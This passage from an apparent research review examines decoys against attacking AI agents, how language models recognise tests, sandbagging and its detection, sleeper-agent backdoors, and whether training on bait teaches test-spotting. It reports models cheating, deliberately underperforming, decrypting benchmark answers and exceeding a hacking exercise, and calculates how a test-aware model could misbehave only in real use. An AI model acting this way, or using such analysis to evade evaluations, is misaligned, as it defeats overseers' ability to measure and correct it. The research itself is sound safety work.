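This is a strong result, although the agents could exploit only 29 of the 60 pairs without a defense. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, account for 24 of those. Zero exploits in 29 independent pairs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, but these pairs aren't fully independent because the same applications recur.

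The agents could still reach the real website and sent many of their calls there. They may have failed partly because they thought they had already succeeded. Nearly 90% of their claims to have completed the task were based on evidence from the decoy.

Both consistency and training seem to matter. A smaller test used another attacker, which exploited 6 of 15 applications when they had no defense. It exploited none when the full system defended them and three when the builder was untrained. When a stronger general model wrote the replies, the attacker exploited four applications without the ledger and the code around it, and one with them. These counts are too small to show how much each part contributes.

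The three attempts were independent runs, so the attackers could not learn from one to the next, and "within three attempts" means three first encounters. AgentSnare changed what lay behind its fake login but advertised the login in the same way every time. An attacker that kept notes from the first run might therefore avoid the login in the second, however convincing the content behind it was.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing such an attacker when they ran Rouxii, which looks for signs of honeypots, with GPT-5.4, but Rouxii had not practiced against AgentSnare. The decoy still absorbed 39.6% of Rouxii's calls, and Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications. It had exploited only three without a defense, however, so there was little room for the defense to reduce that number. Rouxii relied on decoy evidence for 78% of its success claims, compared with 97% for the ordinary GPT-5.4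 agent, which suggests that Rouxii was harder to fool.

### What a fair test of co-adaptation needs

In their main experiments, researchers trained only the defender for four of the seven learning defenses in this section: BALLAST, PoolFlip, AgentSnare and the system by Bose and colleagues. For the other three, they trained both sides but used abstract games. When researchers test attacking agents, they almost always use static targets that never detect or respond to an attack, according to *ZERO-APT* (2026).

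A fair test would retrain both sides over many rounds on a realistic network. After each round, the attacker would keep its notes or update its weights, and the defender would learn from its records of the attack. Both would need comparable training budgets, since a defender that trains for a month would look stronger than it is against an attacker that trains for an hour. The test would count both real compromises and disruption to ordinary users, because a defender could prevent compromises by taking everything offline.

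The final test should use opponents that neither side met in training, preferably built by another team on a different model. Otherwise the two sides may only have learned each other's habits, as the copies in PoolFlip did. Playing each new attacker against the earlier defenders, and each new defender against the earlier attackers, would show whether they are improving or repeating old strategies. A tenth-round defender that beats the tenth-round attacker but loses to the third-round attacker has forgotten some of what it learned.

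The test should also vary how fast each side changes. In the earlier example, attackers could find a strong tell from about 15 evictions and as many known real systems. If one company evicts one agent a week, it has about three and a half months to replace its decoys. If 100 such companies use the same decoy product and the attackers pool their results, the attackers reach 15 evictions in about a day. A replacement has to remove the tell as well as change the decoy's appearance, or the attackers' old examples will still work. In simulation, Salman and Bicakci's CAPTCHA solver kept up with monthly changes, but the defender made those changes on a fixed schedule and never learned from the solver.

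## Can models tell a test from real use, and what do they do then?

Current AI models can tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, and newer ones are usually better at it. Some also misbehave less when they take a situation for a test. The size of this effect varies widely between models and experiments, so a good result in a honeypot evaluation is hard to interpret.

### Asking the model

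The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from deployment (ordinary use). Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC score, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

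Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark devoted to whether models can tell a test from real use, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and tested nine leading models on it. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts and twelve models, whose scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors. The two benchmarks use different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

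The wording of the question can affect a model's answer more than the choice of model does. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks that take their tasks from real work. It classified at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the interaction came from. Both answers are defensible. The style of the transcript matters too. In a separate comparison, every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

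Asking a model whether a transcript is a test suggests that it might be one. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts. If the question makes them all seem more test-like by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But the question may affect ambiguous real conversations more than obvious tests. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which assumes that the model answers honestly. A model that hid its ability would score too low, and they know of no work that has tested this assumption.

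### Reading its reasoning

Researchers can instead search the model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. A second model usually scores the reasoning. Under the scoring instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" counts, but the word "test" alone isn't enough.

This method doesn't suggest to the model that it might be in a test, but it misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of some runs. Models that didn't write out their reasoning mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models were unaware of being tested.

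*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* collected 3,000 answers from each of six open models to prompts from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and most of the rest showed only weak or ambiguous signs. The signs were explicit in at most 0.2% of any model's answers.

### Looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Let a(x) be the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one layer after it reads prompt x. The probe's direction is the average difference within the pairs,

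v = (1/16) · Σᵢ [a(userᵢ) − a(evaluatorᵢ)],

and a new prompt's score is a(x)·v / ‖v‖. A low score means that the prompt looks like a test.

In all six models, the probe scored an AUROC above 0.7 on at least one layer. Picking the best of many layers makes the result look better than it is, and at several other layers the probe did worse than chance. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports a best score of 0.829. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584.

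That paper then applied a probe to four sets of material used to study deception. The probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of their prompts as test-like. The 37% set had short descriptions that resembled real situations. This suggests that many safety tests look artificial to the model, although some of the material was dialogue scripted by another model.

A probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models. It can also pick up something that often accompanies tests, such as multiple-choice formatting. Even when a probe shows that information is present, it doesn't show that the model uses it. In the six open models, probe scores barely predicted which answers would mention testing. The rank correlation was never stronger than 0.19, and in four of the models a random direction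 did better. However, pushing the internal activity toward the "test" end of the probe's direction made models mention tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what they write.

### Recognizing the format or the situation

Tests often look different from ordinary requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose by adding test questions in casual language and real requests in benchmark format to the usual combinations. The best of 32 open models scored 0.622 on this mixture, while the best score on ordinary transcripts was 0.714. An instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 called almost anything in benchmark format a test, and its score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

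Larger models seem to rely less on format to spot tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognizing a known benchmark or working out why someone would ask the question.

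The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but a second method, which measured how much each token in the prompt contributed to the verdict, supported the same conclusion. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two related models and about 45% in the larger. If this trend continues in much bigger models, cleaning up the format of a test will help less and less, because natural wording doesn't make an implausible situation plausible.

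Recognizing a test and changing behavior because of it also seem to be separate abilities. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of detection, response to framing and internal representation, and only one of the fifteen correlations between them was statistically significant. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the measures may be more closely linked in the leading models. Even so, a high detection score alone doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests.

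### What the developers report

Developers already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to doubt their results. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 that staged opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often said it suspected a test and probably suspected one in other cases too. OpenAI also acknowledges that such awareness has affected the results of alignment evaluations.

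Anthropic's later system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe more awareness of being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that tests and real use could largely be told apart from the model's internal activity, but that it had seen "only modest behavioral effects."

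*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice.

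| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Audits are tests, so the 43% is not an estimate for ordinary use. It also doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, and, as cheema complains, the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect on behavior. If a model behaved the same way in tests and in real use, its test results would not be misleading even if it recognized every test. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way. Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

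### Changing the belief

To measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change how test-like a situation seems while keeping the opportunity to misbehave the same. One way is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

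This is a large effect in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But it cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a flaw that nobody had planted as bait. It may therefore have done well on the honeypots partly because it recognized them, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

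A warning about testing can also improve behavior for other reasons. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had behaved well only for the grader, calling the situation real should not have had a similar effect. Perhaps any mention of consequences makes them more careful. The Fable experiment did not make this comparison, so part of its effect could have the same cause.

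Nayan and colleagues also gave one small model 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the request was real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% for the real versions to 10.7% for the hypothetical ones, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all the change was toward ambiguous answers.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a study of covert misbehavior in which researchers edited a model's reasoning but not its prompt. Covert behavior increased when they removed remarks about testing and decreased when they inserted such remarks from another transcript. Because the task stays the same, editing the reasoning gives better evidence than editing the prompt that a model's belief about being tested affects its behavior. Neither edit had a complete effect, and the speaker doesn't fully know why.

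Researchers can also steer a model by directly altering its internal activity. Li and colleagues report that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed reasoning models' safety-relevant behavior this way, and they cite similar results from two other groups. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes suppressing one internal direction associated with testing. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately. Apollo had also examined this model and found nothing egregious, but the model had remarked on testing so often that Apollo doubted its results were much evidence either way.

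Models that recognize a test don't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which would make its search ability look better than it was. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) explores the possibility that models misbehave to give researchers what they seem to want. Models may also misbehave because they expect no real consequences in a simulation.

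That last expectation can be dangerous when a test is connected to the outside world. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model that correctly recognized the network as a test could still have wrongly assumed that these people were part of the simulation.

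### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that sees a low score on dangerous skills may release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* simulated sandbagging by instructing Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%.

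Such a low score reveals the deception. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right, and a score of 15.6% is nearly seven standard errors below that. The model must have identified many right answers to avoid them. A model that deliberately scored a believable 40% would be much harder to catch.

One way to catch a model hiding a skill is to add small random numbers to its weights and repeat the test. This noise normally makes a model worse, but the score rises if the noise disrupts whatever is holding the model back before it damages the skill. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that Tice and colleagues (2024) showed this can reveal hidden abilities. It worked both on models instructed to underperform and on models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password.

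Some simple arithmetic shows when the check should work. Let s be the share of questions on which the skill survives the noise, and m the share of those on which the model still holds back. With the Llama figures, and guessing wherever the skill is lost, accuracy is

s·[m·15.6% + (1 − m)·58.6%] + (1 − s)·25%.

| What the noise does | s | m | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
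| Mostly stops the model from holding back | 0.9 | 0.5 | 35.9% |
| Damages only the skill | 0.5 | 1 | 20.3% |
| Destroys the skill completely | 0 | – | 25% |

In the last two rows, accuracy rises even though the noise has revealed no hidden skill, because the model has moved from deliberate errors toward guessing. Testers should therefore look for accuracy that rises to well above chance. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still be hiding a skill, since the mechanism suppressing it could be as robust to noise as the skill itself. Tice and colleagues knew which models were underperforming because those models had been made to underperform. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know this, and also needs access to the weights.

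Steering Llama along the probes' directions to undo the underperformance recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best of fifteen other internal features recovered 25%, which brought accuracy only to about 26%, roughly the level of guessing. A feature associated with Japanese emoticons did almost as well. The steering may have disrupted the deliberate errors without restoring the skill, so a rise in accuracy is easy to misread as recovery.

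Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting the model was in deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, bringing accuracy to about 51%. But this model was underperforming because of an instruction, which another instruction could override. A model with its own reason to underperform might not believe the sentence.

### Unsure everywhere, or good only when watched

A model that can't tell whether it is in a test may behave well everywhere, just as convincing decoys can deter an attacker. In the engagement rule, p becomes the probability the model gives to being in a test, V its gain from misbehaving in real use, and L its loss if a test exposes it. With no cost per attempt, misbehaving pays only if

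(1 − p)V > pL.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that models told they were in deployment still put the probability of being in an evaluation at 15% to 55%. A model that followed this rule would hold back at 15% whenever L was more than 5.7 times V, and at 55% even if L was slightly smaller than V. If models act on such estimates, uncertainty could restrain even a model with bad goals.

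Less hopefully, models may learn to tell tests from real use and behave well only in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a situation looks so real to it that at most 1% of tests would look as real. If its ratings of how real tests and real situations look follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC determines the share of real opportunities in which it can misbehave.

| AUROC | Real opportunities it can use |
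|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.89 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

The same model, with unchanged goals and caution, would seem well behaved almost everywhere at the top of the table but misbehave at most real opportunities at the bottom. Good behavior that depends on the model being unsure whether it is being tested may therefore disappear as it gets better at recognizing tests. Testers can counter this by running more tests. A model with a 1% chance of being fooled by each of 100 independent tests has a 63% chance of exposing itself at least once. Variations on a single scenario would help much less, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

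A model may also behave well whether or not anyone is watching. Comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in monitored real use would help to distinguish these cases. It would also help to check whether its test behavior changes when researchers make it less likely to suspect a test.

| Model | Misconduct in real use compared with tests | When researchers weaken its suspicion in tests |
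|---|---|---|
| Behaves well regardless | Equally rare | No change |
| Holds back everywhere because it is unsure | Equally rare | Increases |
| Holds back only in tests | More common | Increases |

The experiments on reasoning and internal activity belong to the last column, and they suggest that at least some models behave well partly because they suspect a test. Steering can damage a model generally, though, so researchers need to check that steering it in random directions doesn't have the same effect. There is far less evidence from real use, where serious misconduct may be rare and hard to spot.

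Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the newer models still behaved well after researchers weakened their suspicion of being tested, that would favor the training explanation. If the misconduct came back, and random steering didn't bring it back, the improvement probably depended on recognizing the test.

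## Does training on bait make models better at spotting tests?

Training on bait can make a model quicker to suspect a test, but so can training without bait. The evidence that models come to suspect tests more often is much stronger than the evidence that they become better at telling tests from real use. Researchers have also trained attackers in simulated networks with decoys, but those experiments provide little evidence about how the attackers would handle decoys they had not seen in training.

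### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves in 60% of the situations it believes are real. It recognizes 20% of the staged temptations in its training, so it misbehaves in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of them. The developer penalizes every instance, and the rate falls to 12%.

The model could have reached 12% by becoming better behaved, so that it misbehaves in only 15% of the situations it takes for real and recognizes 20% of the bait (0.15 × 0.8 = 12%). It could also have kept misbehaving in 60% of the situations it takes for real, but learned to recognize 80% of the bait (0.6 × 0.2 = 12%). Both versions earn the same reward, but if they never mistake real use for a test, the first misbehaves in 15% of real situations and the second in 60%. The second is also hard to correct with more of the same training, because the developer sees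 few failures to penalize.

This shows how rewards for good behavior around bait could teach a model to spot tests. Awareness of tests may also rise because the training data contains copies or descriptions of them, or because the model is getting better at understanding its situation in general.

To separate these causes, researchers need to vary one at a time. They can train copies of a model with and without documents about testing, or with and without staged temptations. To see what general training does, they can track a model as it trains on subjects such as programming, with neither kind of material included. Few experiments isolate one cause this way, and developers usually change several things at once.

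### A hidden trigger that survived training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to act normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue a harmful goal. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this behavior could survive all the standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their trigger better, so they hid the behavior instead of losing it.

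This could happen if, for example, the trigger is a code word and the model also reacts to a few similar words. Testers who don't know the code word might find only the similar ones, and training would then remove those reactions. The model would still react to the real code word, because nobody tried it, but it would pass every test the testers could think of.

The experiment shows that penalizing a model for misbehaving in tests can make it more selective about when it misbehaves. The researchers planted the hidden behavior themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

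### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train reasoning models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue goals they hide from the people in charge. Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), the training substantially reduced scheming, but some covert actions remained, and part of the improvement came from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

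Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of this training at least doubled how often the model mentioned being tested, in what he calls a very small training run. The researchers had removed examples that mentioned testing from the training material, so the model can't simply have been copying them.

The extra awareness could explain some of the improvement, because editing remarks about testing into or out of the model's reasoning changed its covert behavior. If this effect were as strong as possible, the model would never act covertly in runs where it mentions a test. Doubling the share of such runs from 10% to 20% would then reduce the share in which it might act covertly from 90% to 80%, cutting covert actions by only 11%. Doubling it from 30% to 60% would cut them by 43%.

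A doubling of stated awareness can therefore explain a large improvement only if awareness was already common. Otherwise, the rest of the improvement must come from better behavior or from awareness that the model didn't mention. Hobbhahn raises the second possibility, suggesting that deleting a model's visible remarks about being tested may leave its suspicion in place.

### Awareness that grew without any bait

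The best evidence that general training raises awareness of tests comes from an earlier stage of o3's training, which OpenAI described in March 2026. At that stage, the model was learning to solve hard problems by reinforcement learning and had not yet had any safety training. The share of its answers on alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training environments was about alignment, so the model hadn't earned rewards for resisting bait.

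It never made such remarks on tests of ability, so it wasn't calling every test an alignment test. But on both kinds of test, it reasoned more and more about how somebody might grade or monitor its work, a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming. Sometimes the model searched for the program it assumed would grade it. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where the reasoning length stayed about the same.

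As the model became more aware of being tested, its misconduct increased or stayed similarly high on the tests OpenAI examined most closely. At this stage, the model may have been predicting what would earn a reward, and its predictions were sometimes wrong. For example, one alignment test rewards refusing a dangerous instruction, but a model that recognizes the test may still predict that obeying earns the reward.

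OpenAI then compared the end of this stage with the released model, which had also been through alignment training.

| Test | Answers with metagaming | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Answering honestly when a high score would block release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

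The apparent success in the first row is uncertain because OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. In the last row, both metagaming and misconduct rose. Earlier in training, awareness on this test had increased only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform. It did not increase when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would block release. The incentive to underperform seems to have prompted the model to think about testing.

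### What Anthropic removed, and what came back

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged scenarios much like its honeypot evaluations. The model then behaved deceptively twice on about 52,000 test prompts that included opportunities for blackmail and sabotage. Earlier Claude models had done so consistently. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also reports that the model increasingly said it was being tested as training went on. These remarks came mostly from training environments about high-stakes ethical decisions by agents.

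Anthropic then compared the model's internal activity in an early version and the final one. It used a tool that splits the activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognizable theme. On honeypots very similar to those used in training, a feature for fake or suspicious content grew most. It was also among the ten that grew most on three other sets of honeypots. The features changed little on ordinary documents, and on random chat questions the growth was mostly in features for the format of a conversation.

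We would expect this pattern if practice on bait had taught the model to treat bait as fake, but it's hard to be sure without a copy of the model trained on everything except the bait. Another feature that grew strongly on the blackmail scenarios responds to discussions of AI safety, including on the website LessWrong, so the model may have been connecting the scenarios with things it had read about such tests.

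When AISI tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5, the model commented unprompted on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the models to sort situations into tests and real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the earlier ones. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model may have been able to recognize tests from early on, and that training made the idea come to mind more readily. If so, training on bait made the model suspect tests more often without making it better at telling them from real use.

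Test awareness did not explain all of the improvement in behavior either. When Anthropic suppressed the features linked to testing, the model never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Features for certain misaligned AI characters had also weakened during training, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

Anthropic did not train its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots, according to the model's *System Card* (2025). Instead, the company trained it on conversations in which users faced ethical problems of their own. Comparing the two models is the closest thing to an experiment on whether rewarding good behavior around bait makes models better at spotting tests, although the models also differed in other ways.

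An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training the two models' rates were about the same. Anthropic suspects that it had replaced one cause of these mentions with another. It had taught the model to think carefully about why a user might be asking something, and one possible reason for an odd request is that somebody is running a test.

Removing the bait may still have helped by making the model's good behavior depend less on suspecting a test, even though it didn't lastingly reduce the suspicion. Suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness increased its misconduct only slightly in a few settings, and suppressing random features often had a similar effect. Anthropic judges that awareness influenced Opus 4.5's behavior noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, though it used somewhat different tests for the two models.

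Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports some less obvious triggers. In about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts, features for test awareness became active for a genuine reason. The triggers included long, emotionally intense conversations meant to teach the model not to go along with everything a user says, and broken tasks, such as using an empty database or proving a false theorem. Developers who leave many faulty tasks in training may be teaching models to expect tricks.

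The same document describes a case of test material leaking into training data. In a December 2024 study, researchers told Claude that a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to these instructions when the prompt didn't contain them. Anthropic believes Opus 4 did this because it had trained on many transcripts released with the study. The final Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned the company, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words still produced text linking the prompt to Jones Foods, and often to December 2024.

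Later models haven't followed a steady trend. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less than Opus 4.5 did, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that stated awareness of testing was higher again than in Opus 4.7.

### Controlled studies on open models

In 2026 researchers began to test the possible causes one at a time. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) examined test material in the training data. The researchers trained models from three families to predict the text of invented documents, about 106 million tokens in total, that described seven typical traits of evaluations. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks, even though nobody had rewarded them for good behavior.

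That is good evidence that reading about tests can be enough to change the results. This matters for developers because research papers and blog posts about evaluations end up in training data. But reading so much about safety evaluations might also make a model more cautious in general, so the evidence doesn't prove that the models were consciously checking for tests. A comparison with realistic requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

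*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) studied a single open model, using versions that its developer had saved at many points in training and released. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave each version the same 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, eight times each, and counted how often a possible test came up in its reasoning.

At the end of basic training on general text, the rate was only about 1.2%. It became substantial when the model learned to imitate example answers, then dropped sharply in the next stage, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. In the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, it rose again by about half on average. The rate also roughly doubled between two versions of the model, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which is an unusually clean comparison because they differ only in about three extra weeks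 of this last stage.

The example answers explain much of the earlier rise. DeepSeek-R1, another company's model, wrote them, and it mentioned a possible test in 21% of its answers to 6,735 safety prompts. One model can therefore learn to suspect tests through ordinary imitation of another. In the next stage, the preferred answers mentioned tests 8% of the time and the rejected ones 1.6%. Bharadwaj and Kirk think awareness fell because 8% is still much less than 21%. This is plausible but not fully satisfying, since training that favors the answers that mention tests more often might be expected to raise awareness.

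The researchers couldn't find the source of the rise in the final stage because the developer hadn't released the model's attempts from that stage. They also compared the model's answers to the same question to check whether it refused more often when it mentioned a test. The link between mentioning a test and refusing seemed to strengthen during reinforcement learning, but the results varied a lot.

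*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across model families, larger models also tend to be more aware of being tested. This fits the idea that awareness comes with general ability. But larger models also remember more of what they have read, including any test material, so comparing sizes doesn't fully separate the effect of general ability from that of memory.

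Across these studies, training on bait is only one of several causes of models getting better at spotting tests, and it has the least direct evidence. The best available evidence is the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, where removing the bait seemed to help only for a while.

### Attackers trained among decoys

Robotics researchers have long varied training conditions to prepare robots for unfamiliar ones. A robot that learns to walk in one simulation may fall over in the real world, where the floor is more slippery and its motors are weaker. In domain randomization, the simulator changes such details at random in every practice run. The robot learns what works best on average across these variations, and real-world conditions may then fall within the range it has trained on.

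A defender who varies decoys at random could help an attacker in the same way. Suppose an attacker records 1,000 yes-or-no details about each system it studies. The defender sets all but one of them by coin toss on decoys and real systems alike, and the remaining detail reliably distinguishes the two. After five labeled examples, about 60 of the random details will still match the labels perfectly by chance. After ten examples about two will, and after twenty almost certainly none, so the random changes will have helped the attacker rule out every detail except the one that identifies decoys.

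If the decoys never change, the attacker might rely on a detail that the next product doesn't share. Varying them a little can be worse in the long run than it looks, because it can push the attacker to rely on details that other products do share. To avoid that, the defender has to know every difference between the decoys and real systems and vary all of them.

Reinforcement learning can teach an attacker to avoid a decoy that stays in one place. *GAIL-PT* (2022) trained agents to find a route through a simulated network to a sensitive machine. Agents earned 100 points for reaching the machine and lost points for falling into a honeypot. With 20,000 rounds of practice per scenario, the agent learned to go around the honeypot in the small network that had one. But an agent can do this by remembering where the honeypot is, without learning what honeypots look like.

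*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) describes a more detailed experiment in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for training attackers and defenders. The network had nine real machines, to which the researchers added up to nine copies that served as decoys or honeypots. The attacker could never take over a decoy, but it could take over a honeypot, where it would find only fake passwords and dead ends.

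They compared four attackers. Two used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring. One stored its estimates in a lookup table and the other in a neural network. The third attacker followed a fixed rule, trying any password it found, and the fourth acted at random. The table shows the share of attacks that took over the whole real network when the fakes were near the start of the attacker's route.

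| Attacker | With decoys | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 65% | 27% |
| Q-learning with a neural network | 59% | 19% |
| Random actions | 59% | 19% |
| Always tries passwords first | 0% | 0% |

Honeypots hindered attackers more than decoys did, partly because they offered many more useless things to try. The attacker that always tried passwords did worst, since that habit made it vulnerable to fake ones. But the neural network did no better than random actions, and the table only a little better. Their training gave them little or no advantage, so the experiment is a poor test of what attackers can learn from practising among decoys.

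The scoring gave them little reason to avoid decoys anyway. Taking over a real machine earned 1,000 points, touching a decoy for the first time cost 100, and each attempt cost 1. Under the engagement rule, an attacker with those stakes should keep attacking until decoys make up

(1,000 − 1) / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91%

of its targets, and here they never exceeded half. No defender was there to throw the attacker out.

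Walter and colleagues showed that the simulator could model deception, as they had intended, but they didn't report a test on unfamiliar decoys. Such a test would train one group of attackers on some kinds of decoy and another group, for equally long, on a network without any. It would then try both groups on those decoys and on new kinds. If the first group did better on the new kinds, practice would have taught it something general. If it did better only on the kinds it had trained on, it would just have memorized them.

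### Tests that teach less

Keeping tests out of training is the most obvious remedy. It deals with leaked test material and with rewards for spotting bait, but not with awareness that comes from general training. Its drawback is that a developer who finds a model doing something terrible in a staged scenario will want to train it not to, and this rules out using that scenario. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic taught the same principles through different kinds of situation, which is a reasonable compromise. Developers can also remove other models' remarks about testing before using their answers as training examples, but the anti-scheming results suggest that awareness may return.

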